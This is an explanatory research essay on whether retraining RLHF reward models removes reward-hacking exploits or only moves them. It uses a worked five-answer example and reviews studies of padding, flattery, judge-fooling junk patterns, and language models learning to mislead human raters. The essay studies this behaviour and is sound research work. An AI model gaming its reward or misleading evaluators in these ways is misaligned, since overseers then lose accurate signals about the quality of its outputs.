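# Does retraining a reward model remove exploits or only move them?

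## How a reward model is retrained, and what is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Training requires far more judgements than people could make, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well on the predictions. For mathematics and programming, developers now mostly use rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes a test. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models remain valuable for open-ended work, and test them on clinical counselling and creative writing.

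A reward model scores some outputs too highly, and training the language model against it makes those outputs more common. The usual remedy is to collect new judgements on the language model's latest outputs, retrain the reward model on them and train the language model again. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for each prompt. It usually starts as a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. For each prompt, the developer samples two outputs from this starting policy, and a human rater picks the better one.

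The reward model is usually a language model too, with an added layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an output. Write R(A) for the score of output A. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and four points to 98%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters made.

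The policy is trained next. In one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. The update then makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Baldo and colleagues used 512 outputs per step, in groups of 16, so the reward model scored about 100,000 outputs over 200 steps with no rater involved.

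Developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy. In the form that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use, training maximises the following quantity for an output y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, and β a weight that the developer chooses. An output that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start loses 4.6β points. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers measure in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A divergence of 10 nats means, roughly, that the policy's typical output is 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start. A long answer can reach that ratio through small increases in the probability of each of its hundreds of words.

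### Why a fixed reward model fails

Padding is a common example. Suppose that longer answers won most of the original comparisons because they contained more information. A reward model trained on those comparisons will treat length as a sign of quality, and policy training will then lengthen answers well past the point where length helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls such stylistic shortcuts, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. It adds that raters may also favour a long answer because it looks thorough.

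An exploit is a kind of output that the reward model overrates and that training therefore makes more common. Some exploits are odder than padding. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model on the reward model's score alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Their story-writing model came to use the word "galactic" in nearly every story, whatever the prompt. Opening a reply with "Okay" is harmful only when the model does it repeatedly.

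*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of overoptimisation. It used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, and then optimised outputs against the smaller models. The large model's score, called the gold reward, rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the two diverge.

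Part of the explanation is selection. If each score is the output's real quality plus a random error, picking the highest scores favors both good outputs and outputs with large positive errors. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half the gain comes from error. Gao and colleagues point out that selection on this kind of noise would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but would never make it fall.

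For a fall, something else has to go wrong, and they expect the main cause to be the move away from familiar outputs. The reward model was fitted to pairs from the starting policy, and among those pairs longer answers may really have been better. Policy training then shifts the outputs towards lengths that hardly occurred in the comparisons, where this pattern no longer holds and no label corrects it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model that cannot represent the raters' judgements exactly will learn the best approximation for the outputs in its training data, which is generally not the best one for the policy's new outputs. Even unlimited comparisons from the old distribution may therefore lead to the wrong policy.

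The KL penalty helps, though crudely, by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping the training early, in that the gold reward at a given divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones of the same size, and an irritating habit can add very little to it. If 1% of replies opened with "Okay" at the start of training and 60% did at the end, that change alone would amount to about 2 nats, while the policies of Wolf and colleagues moved by more than 200.

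A developer could collect more comparisons at the outset, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the divergence a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it. Ten times as many labels would therefore add about 2.3 nats. Their theory assumes, however, that the developer chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. Retraining drops that assumption, because the developer collects new labels on outputs the policy has learned to produce.

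### One retraining round

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early version of the loop at the AI company Anthropic, which ran it on a roughly weekly cycle. A round goes like this:

1. The developer draws pairs of outputs from the current policy, which by now produces whatever the last reward model scored highly.
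2. Raters pick the better output of each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with some or all of the old ones and trains a new reward model on them.
4. The developer trains a policy against the new reward model, usually with the KL penalty in place, and the next round starts from its outputs.

In the padding case, most answers in the second round's pairs are long. Length no longer separates preferred answers from rejected ones as it did, and raters who dislike padding will choose the more concise answer. The new reward model can learn from those choices that longer is not always better.

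This only works while the policy's outputs still differ in the relevant respect. If every reply opens with "Okay", no comparison between two replies can show that raters prefer replies without it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors can build up and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. Bai and colleagues noticed that RLHF tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, and partly got around this by showing raters outputs from several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds.

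Developers have several important choices when retraining a reward model, including what to do with old labels. Wolf and colleagues distinguish training on only the newest comparisons, training on all comparisons so far, and training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Keeping everything makes each round more expensive than the last. Discarding old comparisons saves money but leaves the new reward model with fewer examples of ordinary outputs and of mistakes that earlier labels had corrected. A developer can also keep the old reward models and score each output by the average or the lowest of all the models' scores.

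Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing with the last one. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model wastes the computation already spent, but it also removes any bad behavior the policy learned. Continuing from the previous round keeps the benefit of that computation along with the bad behavior, and the policy's divergence from the original model accumulates. Its outputs may also become so uniform that further training has little variation to learn from. A compromise is to interpolate between the parameters of the original model and the latest policy, and start from the result.

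The developer must still choose how often to retrain. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations*, retraining after too little policy training wastes some of the information in the labels. If the developer waits too long, the policy reaches regions where the reward model is unreliable. The developer may not notice, because detecting the problem requires labelled outputs from those regions. Measuring the KL divergence, or the disagreement among several reward models, gives an indirect warning.

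### Three claims about the loop

It is open to dispute whether retraining fixes the underlying problem. Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated retraining resolves overoptimisation, only delays it, or repeats it in other forms. In their simulations, overoptimisation shrank over the rounds but did not disappear.

The first view, called closing, holds that retraining lowers the largest error the policy can reach, beyond repairing the particular exploit that raters saw. Bai and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis. They had found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a shortage of data there. A policy trained to score highly produces outputs in that range, so labels on its outputs should make the next reward model more accurate where it was weakest, and so allow a better policy. On this view, labels that penalise padding also improve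 how the reward model scores empty text in general, and the next policy finds fewer exploits of any kind.

Relocation is the claim that retraining fixes the targeted exploit, but the policy then learns a different one of similar size. For example, answers get shorter but start to fill up with headings or compliments to the user. On this view, the gap between score and quality is about the same at the end of each round. Wang and colleagues describe a dynamic of this kind, in which a policy adapts to each improvement in its evaluator and the underlying pressure may be redirected or concealed instead of eliminated. Wolf and colleagues draw a comparison with adversarial policies, which are trained to defeat another system by provoking its mistakes.

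The third claim, drift, is that over the rounds the reward model gets better at predicting raters, so its remaining errors are increasingly the raters' own errors about quality. Gao and colleagues had already identified the problem of raters choosing an output that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that human feedback had trained to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments could not capture this problem, because the model that supplied the labels also defined what counted as good. If drift is right, fresh labels will not remove such errors, because the labels come from the raters who make them. Even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reward the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

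These claims are partly compatible. Closing and relocation conflict if both describe the largest error the policy can still reach after a given round, because that error either has fallen substantially or has not. Both can be true of separate errors or separate stages of the loop. Padding might disappear for good while one verbal tic replaces another, and a fluent but false claim might survive every round because no rater checks it. Early rounds might reduce the largest error, while later ones only replace one exploit with another. Drift is compatible with closing and even requires some of it, because the raters' own mistakes can become the main source of error only once the reward model predicts the raters well.

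## What counts as closing, moving or hiding an exploit

A reward model can overrate an output because it predicts the raters' judgments badly, or because it predicts them well and the raters are wrong. Telling the two problems apart requires three numbers for each output.

### Two sources of error

Q is the output's true quality by the standard the developer cares about, J is the raters' judgement of that quality, and R is the reward model's score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. In its programming task, Q is whether a program passes every test in the problem's suite, which has 34 tests on average. J is whether a student who has ten minutes to evaluate the program decides that it works. R is based on only the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their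 own.

The reward model's total error on an output is R − Q. Subtracting J and adding it back splits the total in two:

R − Q = (R − J) + (J − Q)

The learning error, R − J, is how much higher the reward model rates the output than the raters do. The rater error, J − Q, is how far the raters' rating exceeds the output's true quality.

A label records what a rater preferred, so it carries information about Q only through J. If raters usually choose answer A over answer B, the reward model that best fits their choices scores A higher, whether or not A is better. With enough accurate labels on an output, R comes to equal J and the learning error disappears. The total error is then J − Q, and further labels from the same raters under the same conditions do not change it. Reducing it would take different judgements, for example from raters with more time or expertise.

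These subtractions assume that the three numbers share a scale. Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so a raw score is not directly comparable with a judgement. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's outputs average zero. Wolf and colleagues rescale scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and prove that this makes two reward functions identical if one is only a shifted or stretched copy of the other. Overrating an output therefore means overrating it relative to other outputs, usually those of the starting policy.

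J is a simplification too, because raters disagree. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) attributes the flaws of reward models to disagreement among annotators and to the difficulty of learning a good reward model even when they agree perfectly. It reports that annotators' scores matched those of domain experts about 70% of the time. Some of the mismatch is probably random and would average out over more raters. J here means the average over many raters, so J − Q counts only the errors that raters tend to share.

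Whether raters can be wrong depends on what their judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement about what outputs should be, providing evidence, and exercising authority. Raters who provide evidence, for example about whether a program runs, can be wrong, and J − Q measures by how much. When raters have authority, their considered verdict settles what counts as good, so rater error is zero by definition. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the role that suits each. A developer who did this might give raters authority over the tone of answers and still find rater error in their judgements of accuracy.

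### A loop with five answers

Suppose that a policy can give five answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Q | J | R | R − J | J − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B: padded | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| C: flattering | 3 | 4.5 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| D: well-formatted nonsense | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| E: wrong but hard to check | 2 | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 5 |

In each round, the policy converges on the answer with the highest R. Raters label that answer, and retraining sets its R to J and leaves the other scores unchanged. Retraining a real reward model would also change its scores for similar answers, which is much of the reason to think retraining closes exploits. The example doesn't depend on that effect.

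The policy starts with the padded answer, B, which scores 9. The labels cut B's score to 4, so the policy moves to the flattering answer, C, which scores 8. C then drops to 4.5, and the policy moves to D, the nonsense answer, which scores 7. When D falls to 1, E has the highest score, 6.5. E is wrong, but raters can't easily tell, and they judge it a 7. Their labels raise E's score, and the policy stays on E permanently. The quality of the policy's answers over the five rounds is 4, 3, 1, 2 and 2.

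The last repair makes the reward model worse, because E's small negative learning error had been cancelling part of its rater error. Removing the learning error raises E's total error from 4.5 to 5.

Without E in the list, the policy would have moved from D to A, whose score was correct from the start, and stayed there with a quality of 6. The repairs to B, C and D are the same in both cases, so a single answer that raters misjudge determines whether the loop ends on the best answer or the second-worst.

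A developer who stopped after two repairs would see neither ending. By then the exploit has moved from padding to flattery to nonsense, and quality has fallen from 4 to 1, even though both repairs worked as intended. The exploit appears only to have moved, but there is now just one answer that the reward model still overrates compared with the raters' judgement.

The starting scores also matter. If A had started at R = 0, the policy wouldn't have tried it until labels had lowered every other answer's score below zero, which never happens here because raters give even the nonsense a 1. With E left out, the loop would correct the scores of B, C and D, and the policy would settle on C at 4.5, with a quality of 3. No answer would then be overrated compared with J. The loop labels only what the policy produces, and the policy produces what the reward model already scores highly, so a good answer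 whose score is too low can go unnoticed. Real policies sample more widely than this one and might find A by chance.

### The three claims in these terms

To compare rounds fairly, the developer has to train the policy equally hard in each one, with the same method, starting point and limit on divergence. Under this training, an output is within the policy's reach if the policy will at some stage produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Let M be the largest learning error among the outputs within reach.

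- Closing means that retraining lowers M. It is complete if M falls to about zero.
- Relocation means that retraining removes the learning error of the exploit that raters found, M stays about the same, and the policy settles on a different kind of output with a similar learning error.
- Drift means that over the rounds the learning error of the policy's outputs shrinks and the rater error doesn't shrink with it, so that J − Q makes up a growing share of R − Q.

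The restriction to outputs within reach matters a lot in practice. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against language-model judges, some of which often accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer. The untrained model produced any of 14 known junk patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the policy had almost no chance of finding the judges' flaws. In three control runs that did nothing to make the patterns more common, none took hold within 300 steps.

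In the five-answer loop, the policy can reach every answer, and M starts at 6 because of D. Repairing B and then C leaves M at 6, and repairing D reduces it to zero. The loop therefore shows relocation for two rounds and then complete closing. It also shows drift, because the answer the policy finally settles on has no learning error left but has a rater error of 5.

A developer never observes M directly. In each round, the developer sees only the learning error of the answer the policy chose, here 5, then 3.5, then 6. The policy chooses the answer with the highest score, which may not be the one with the largest error, and the worst-judged answer in the table came third. So the error found in one round is only a lower bound on M, and a drop from 5 to 3.5 is weak evidence of closing.

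### Measuring each one

Researchers usually measure closing by the gap between R and J at equal KL divergence. They plot the average of each against divergence for every round's policy and read off the difference at the same point, say 100 nats. The gap narrows from round to round if retraining closes exploits, and stays roughly as wide if retraining only moves them. Wolf and colleagues compare four rounds this way, with a gold reward in place of J.

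Policies with equal divergence can put different amounts of pressure on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that picking the best of many samples produces far less divergence than reinforcement learning does for a similar effect. Choosing the best of 60,000 outputs produces a divergence of only about 10 nats. They also note that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward. Comparing policies at equal divergence is safest when they share a training method and a starting point. Wolf and colleagues' curves for policies that continue from the previous round start at a high divergence and don't line up point by point with those for policies that restart.

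Averages can also hide rare, large errors, so Wolf and colleagues add a statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, that compares the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold scores. But this statistic doesn't match the scores output by output. A reward model that gave the worst outputs the best scores, and the best outputs the worst, could still produce the right distribution.

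Another measure is the number of training steps before hacking starts. Every 10 steps, Lyu and colleagues sample two answers to each of 100 test problems and calculate the share of the 200 answers that show a given junk pattern and are wrong, but that the judge still approves. They define the start of hacking as the first of two consecutive checks at which this share is at least five percentage points above its level at step 0. Using the rise instead of the level keeps the judge's initial mistakes from counting as hacking.

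A later start to hacking helps a developer who plans a short training run, but it doesn't show that the exploit is closed. Lyu and colleagues found that the starting time was roughly inversely proportional to the product of how often the untrained policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. If hacking starts twice as late, the new policy may have begun by producing the exploit half as often, with the judge's flaw unchanged. The developer would have to keep training well past the old starting point to learn whether the gap eventually grows as large as before.

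Showing that an exploit has moved also requires a list of the exploits found in each round. Baldo and colleagues have a language model read 32 outputs every five steps and list behaviours that the reward model appears to favour. They keep a behaviour only if it turns up for at least two prompts, and a second check discards any that an earlier entry already covers. Lyu and colleagues use fixed detectors for their 14 patterns, which are more exact but would miss any other pattern.

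The number of exploits on such a list depends on how finely someone sorts them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a reward from a language model judge that checked each answer against written criteria. They sorted 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit into three kinds of mistake: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, treating something unstated as stated, and settling for loosely related content. Each kind accounted for about a third of the cases, and the shares hardly changed during training. Someone who sorted the same cases by subject or wording might well have reported new exploits at every check.

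Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, can fail to show whether retraining closed, moved or hid an exploit. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs, built to penalise the exploits on their list, to some 30,000 original ones. Test accuracy went from 78.48% to 78.61% after retraining, and the policy trained on the new model still ended up hacking it. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy can move to outputs that the set doesn't contain.

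Measuring drift requires an independent check of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between the training reward and a signal of quality that depends on neither the judge nor the criteria used in training. Baldo and colleagues use outside benchmarks, and treat a falling score alongside a rising reward as the sign of hacking. Such a result shows that R − Q is growing, but researchers also need J for the same outputs to tell which part of the gap is responsible.

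Mahmoud and colleagues come close to separating learning error from rater error. They have three stronger models apply the same criteria to the same answers, and count the credit that the training judge gave but all three refuse, which corresponds to learning error. They then have strong judges rate answers without the list of criteria. If these judges prefer an answer with the list but rate it worse without it, the fault is in the list, which corresponds to rater error. The parallel is loose because all these judges are language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference, not ground truth.

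The equivalent with people is to have ordinary raters judge each round's outputs, then recheck the same outputs using either experts with no time limit or a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues use the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people approve. They calculate it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the rates before and after cover the same questions. With drift, the difference between R and J would shrink while the false positive rate held steady or rose.

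### Hard cases

Suppose raters penalise padding, answers get shorter, and the next policy fills them with headings and bullet points. Padding and formatting might be two exploits, or two forms of a single exploit, looking thorough. A practical test is whether the same labels repair both. If comparisons that penalise padding also lower the scores of needlessly formatted answers, the two share a cause and can reasonably be counted as one exploit. If the padding disappears but the learning error on formatting is unchanged, they are separate.

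Some evidence supports keeping them separate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people. For list formatting, the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate of the five features tested. The rate was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness, and it was also substantial for length. In a sample of these models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

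So the preference for lists seems to come largely from the raters, while the preference for length comes more from the reward model. A change from padding to heavy formatting may therefore be drift that looks like relocation. If the lists make the answers better, though, there is no exploit to explain.

If M hasn't fallen, retraining hasn't closed anything, however many exploits we count. Counting one exploit in a new form means the repair failed, while counting two means the repair worked on the first and the policy moved to the second.

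An exploit can also come back because the developer has thrown away old labels. If the five-answer loop kept only the newest label, B's score would return to 9 once raters had labelled C, and C's would return to 8 once they had labelled B again. The policy would alternate between padding and flattery forever. This isn't relocation as defined here, because the earlier repair hasn't lasted. The developer can tell the difference by scoring the first round's outputs with every later reward model. If their learning error has grown back, the developer can fix this by keeping the old labels. With these numbers, though, the loop that keeps only the newest label does better than the one that keeps them all, since its quality alternates between 4 and 3 and never falls to E's 2.

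A new exploit may be less harmful than the one it replaces. Suppose retraining replaces padding, which has a learning error of 5, with a verbal habit that has an error of 1, and no worse exploit is within reach. M has then fallen by four-fifths, so retraining has mostly closed the gap even though a new exploit has appeared. Because there is no natural cut-off for a "similar" error, reporting the ratio of M after retraining to M before is more informative. A ratio near 0 counts as closing, and a ratio near 1 with a new kind of exploit counts as moving.

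However, learning error can fall while harm rises. Between B and C, the learning error drops from 5 to 3.5, but quality also drops, from 4 to 3. A developer who tracked only R − J would record an improvement in a round that made the answers worse.

Repetition is harder to fit to the definitions than any of these cases. When most counselling replies open with "Okay", no single reply has a large error of either kind, because the fault is in the collection as a whole. Raters and quality checks can catch it only by looking at many outputs together or at entire conversations. Baldo and colleagues' counselling benchmark rates entire conversations. When they trained on the reward model's score alone, the benchmark's rating for natural, unformulaic language fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, the steepest fall of its five ratings.

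### What gold-reward simulations can't test

In the simulations of Gao and colleagues and of Wolf and colleagues, the gold reward supplies both the labels and the final score, so J equals Q. Rater error is therefore zero for every output, and R − Q is all learning error. These simulations are well suited to testing closing and relocation because researchers can get an exact J for any number of outputs, including strange ones from late in training, which would be too expensive with human raters. But they can't produce drift, however many rounds are run, because drift requires rater error to become a larger share of R − Q, and here it is always zero.

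The five answers show how misleading the result could be. If J is the gold reward, E scores 7, the highest of the five. The policy moves through B, C and D as before and ends on E, with no learning error left. The experimenter would report that retraining had succeeded completely, even though E's true quality is 2.

Researchers could simulate rater error by having one model supply the labels and a better model, or a complete set of tests, supply the final score. Wen and colleagues' programming task could be used for this, because it already bases the training reward on two simple tests and the final score on the full suite. Repeated retraining in such a setting could show whether a policy drifts towards errors that the labels miss. Researchers would still choose the size of the rater errors, so the simulation couldn't show how often people make them.

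## Why fresh labels should close exploits

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a learning system as an adversary of its own reward function. The system looks for any way to score highly, while the function stays fixed. The paper suggests making the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly but people would rate low. That agent would need to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks.

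*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes an early case for the retraining loop. In preliminary experiments, agents had learned to exploit frozen reward models, and the paper argues that people who give feedback during training can spot and correct such exploits. It also says that uncertainty about whether this can work in practice may be the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

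Spelled out, the argument that retraining closes exploits has five premises:

1. Most exploits are learning errors, which arise because the policy's outputs have become unlike the reward model's training data.
2. Policy training finds the outputs that the reward model overrates, so the policy's own samples are the most useful ones to label.
3. Raters judge those samples correctly.
4. The reward model generalises from each correction to similar outputs and keeps the corrections from earlier rounds.
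5. The policy moves little enough between rounds for the labels to keep up.

If these assumptions hold, the largest learning error within the policy's reach should fall over the rounds. This doesn't require the raters to be correct, but concluding that the policy's answers also get better does.

### Exploits as gaps in the training data

Many modern networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that the estimated reward therefore goes towards plus or minus infinity on extreme inputs. Suppose the original answers were 100 to 300 words long, and each extra 100 words really was worth half a point. A reward model that continues the line gives a 2,000-word answer 8.5 points more than a 300-word one. A few labels on 2,000-word answers would replace this extrapolation with data.

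If exploits arise because the reward model has learned too little, more learning should reduce them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data help, but that scaling up isn't always feasible.

However, a reward model can also be wrong about outputs it has seen thousands of times, because it may be too simple to represent what raters care about or the raters themselves may be wrong. More resources could in principle solve the first problem, since even a lookup table would learn the correct reward with enough capacity and unlimited data from the right distribution. This helps little with language, where nobody could fill in the table, and it doesn't correct raters' mistakes.

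### The policy as a search for errors

When the policy starts to favour an output, either raters would also score it highly or the reward model overrates it. Labelling the output shows which is true.

Labelling outputs from the starting policy is much less efficient than labelling outputs from a trained one. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model produced a junk pattern about once in 9,000 responses, so a batch of 10,000 labels would contain roughly one example. If a trained policy used the same pattern in half its answers, 20 labels would contain about ten. The retraining loop also partly meets the 2016 requirement for a powerful checker, because the process that exploits the flaws also finds them.

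The drawback is that such feedback is "only reactive", as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* puts it. Raters can't correct an exploit until the policy has produced it, which is too late if producing it once does serious harm. This matters little for most text, because a bad counselling reply that only a rater reads harms no client. When a single exploit could do serious harm, people can give feedback on hypothetical cases, or developers can train a separate model to search for exploits before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains such a model, but it assumes that the model's outputs are worse than ordinary answers and doesn't ask raters to check.

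### Whether raters judge the samples correctly

Raters' random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but the mistakes they share don't. Policy training will exploit those as readily as it exploits the reward model's learning errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists several kinds of task that people can't evaluate without help, such as machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

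The paper's defence is that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing one. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. For harder tasks, the paper proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people first train assistants on simpler evaluation tasks and then use them to help judge the main task. To evaluate a novel, for example, a person might rely on one assistant's plot summary and another's spelling check. The paper leaves open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

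This reply supports a different premise, that raters judge correctly when they have the right help. So it doesn't justify relying on a loop whose raters work alone for a few minutes per answer, like the students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues.

### Generalising from corrections

Suppose a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of three features, length, headings and flattery, and the raters' judgement is also some weighted sum of those features. The model can then be wrong in only three independent ways, one for each weight. Enough comparisons between short and long answers will correct the weight on length for every answer to every prompt. Once comparisons have also corrected the weights on headings and flattery, the policy has no errors left to exploit.

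A large network could make vastly more, and a correction may not generalise the way a person would expect. Labels that penalise padding might teach it to reject a few stock phrases, or to prefer short answers even when a question needs a long one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* takes adversarial examples as evidence that even a large number of labels may not be enough for a system without human inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that decide how a learner generalises. It also warns that adversarial training, even if it works, might need more data than anyone can afford to collect.

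However, the same paper suggests that systems with broad knowledge of the world may be easier to teach, because they already have concepts close to what people want. If a language model already represents padding as a single concept, a few hundred labels might be enough to attach a penalty to it. This is a hypothesis about particular networks that only experiments can settle.

Keeping earlier corrections is more straightforward, since the developer only has to go on training with the old comparisons.

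### Keeping up with the policy

Between rounds of labeling, training can lead the policy to produce outputs unlike any in the latest batch of comparisons. To limit this, the developer can retrain the reward model more often, strengthen the KL penalty, or restart each round of policy training from the original model. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting was the most robust choice, though it sacrificed some flexibility.

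The penalty sets a definite limit. For a reward R and a penalty weight β, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does Z. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, conclude that no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was at the start. With β = 1 that is a factor of 2.7, with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and with β = 0.01 it is e^100, which is no limit in practice. A strong penalty therefore lets the labels keep up, but by preventing the policy from learning much.

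### Why labels on the learner's own behaviour help

The formal case for collecting labels this way comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a kart-racing game as one example. The usual method trains the program on recordings of the expert's driving. A good driver's laps are much alike, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from a mistake. Once a small steering error takes the program somewhere unfamiliar, it makes further errors.

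Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the program's error rate in the situations the expert visits. Then

cost of program ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

The square appears because the program has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T later steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows all 100 steps to be spoiled. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so a better proof couldn't remove the square.

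Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the program do the driving. The expert then supplies the correct action for each situation the program got into, and the program retrains on these examples together with all the earlier ones. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting programs satisfies

cost of program ≤ cost of expert + uTε_N + a constant

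Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single program on all the situations visited in N rounds, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If u is 1 and ε_N is 1%, the term that was 100 becomes 1. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. In the kart game, more recordings of the expert did not help, while the DAgger program had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

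A version of the argument applies to reward models. In round i, let the loss of a reward model be its average squared learning error on the outputs of the policy trained against R_i, that round's reward model. DAgger's proof relies on no-regret learning, meaning any method for which

average loss of R₁, …, R_N, each in its own round ≤ average loss of the best fixed reward model + γ_N

with γ_N shrinking to zero as N grows. At least one of the N reward models must do no worse than the average. Its scores for the very policy trained against it are then almost as accurate as the best single reward model's scores are across all rounds. No-regret guarantees allow an opponent to choose the losses, so the result holds even though each policy seeks out its reward model's errors.

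This supports the view that retraining closes exploits, but with major caveats. The standard guarantees require a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and a deep network's loss is not. The right-hand side stays large unless a single reward model can fit the labels from every round. The result also concerns average error, so a rare exploit could survive, and γ_N may take far more rounds to shrink than a developer will run.

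### Regret bounds for preference learning

More recent theory deals with comparisons directly. In each round, the policy produces an answer to a prompt, a rater compares it with a second answer, and the policy is updated. The policy's shortfall is how far its expected reward, minus the KL penalty, lies below that of the best possible policy. Regret is the sum of the shortfalls over T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall goes to zero. Each round is one comparison, so a weekly batch of labels contains thousands of rounds.

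Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove such a bound for a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found has a shortfall of at most a constant times

(V + R_max) · e^(2·R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / T )

R_max is the range of the true reward, V limits how far the candidate policies depart from the starting one, and |Π| is the number of candidates. The coverability coefficient, C, is small when one fixed mixture of answers can represent the answers any candidate might produce. Apart from the logarithms, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Regret grows roughly as √T.

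Other methods have even stronger guarantees. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL penalty to prove that regret grows at most logarithmically with T when the learner observes rewards directly. Wu and colleagues obtain the same rate from comparisons.

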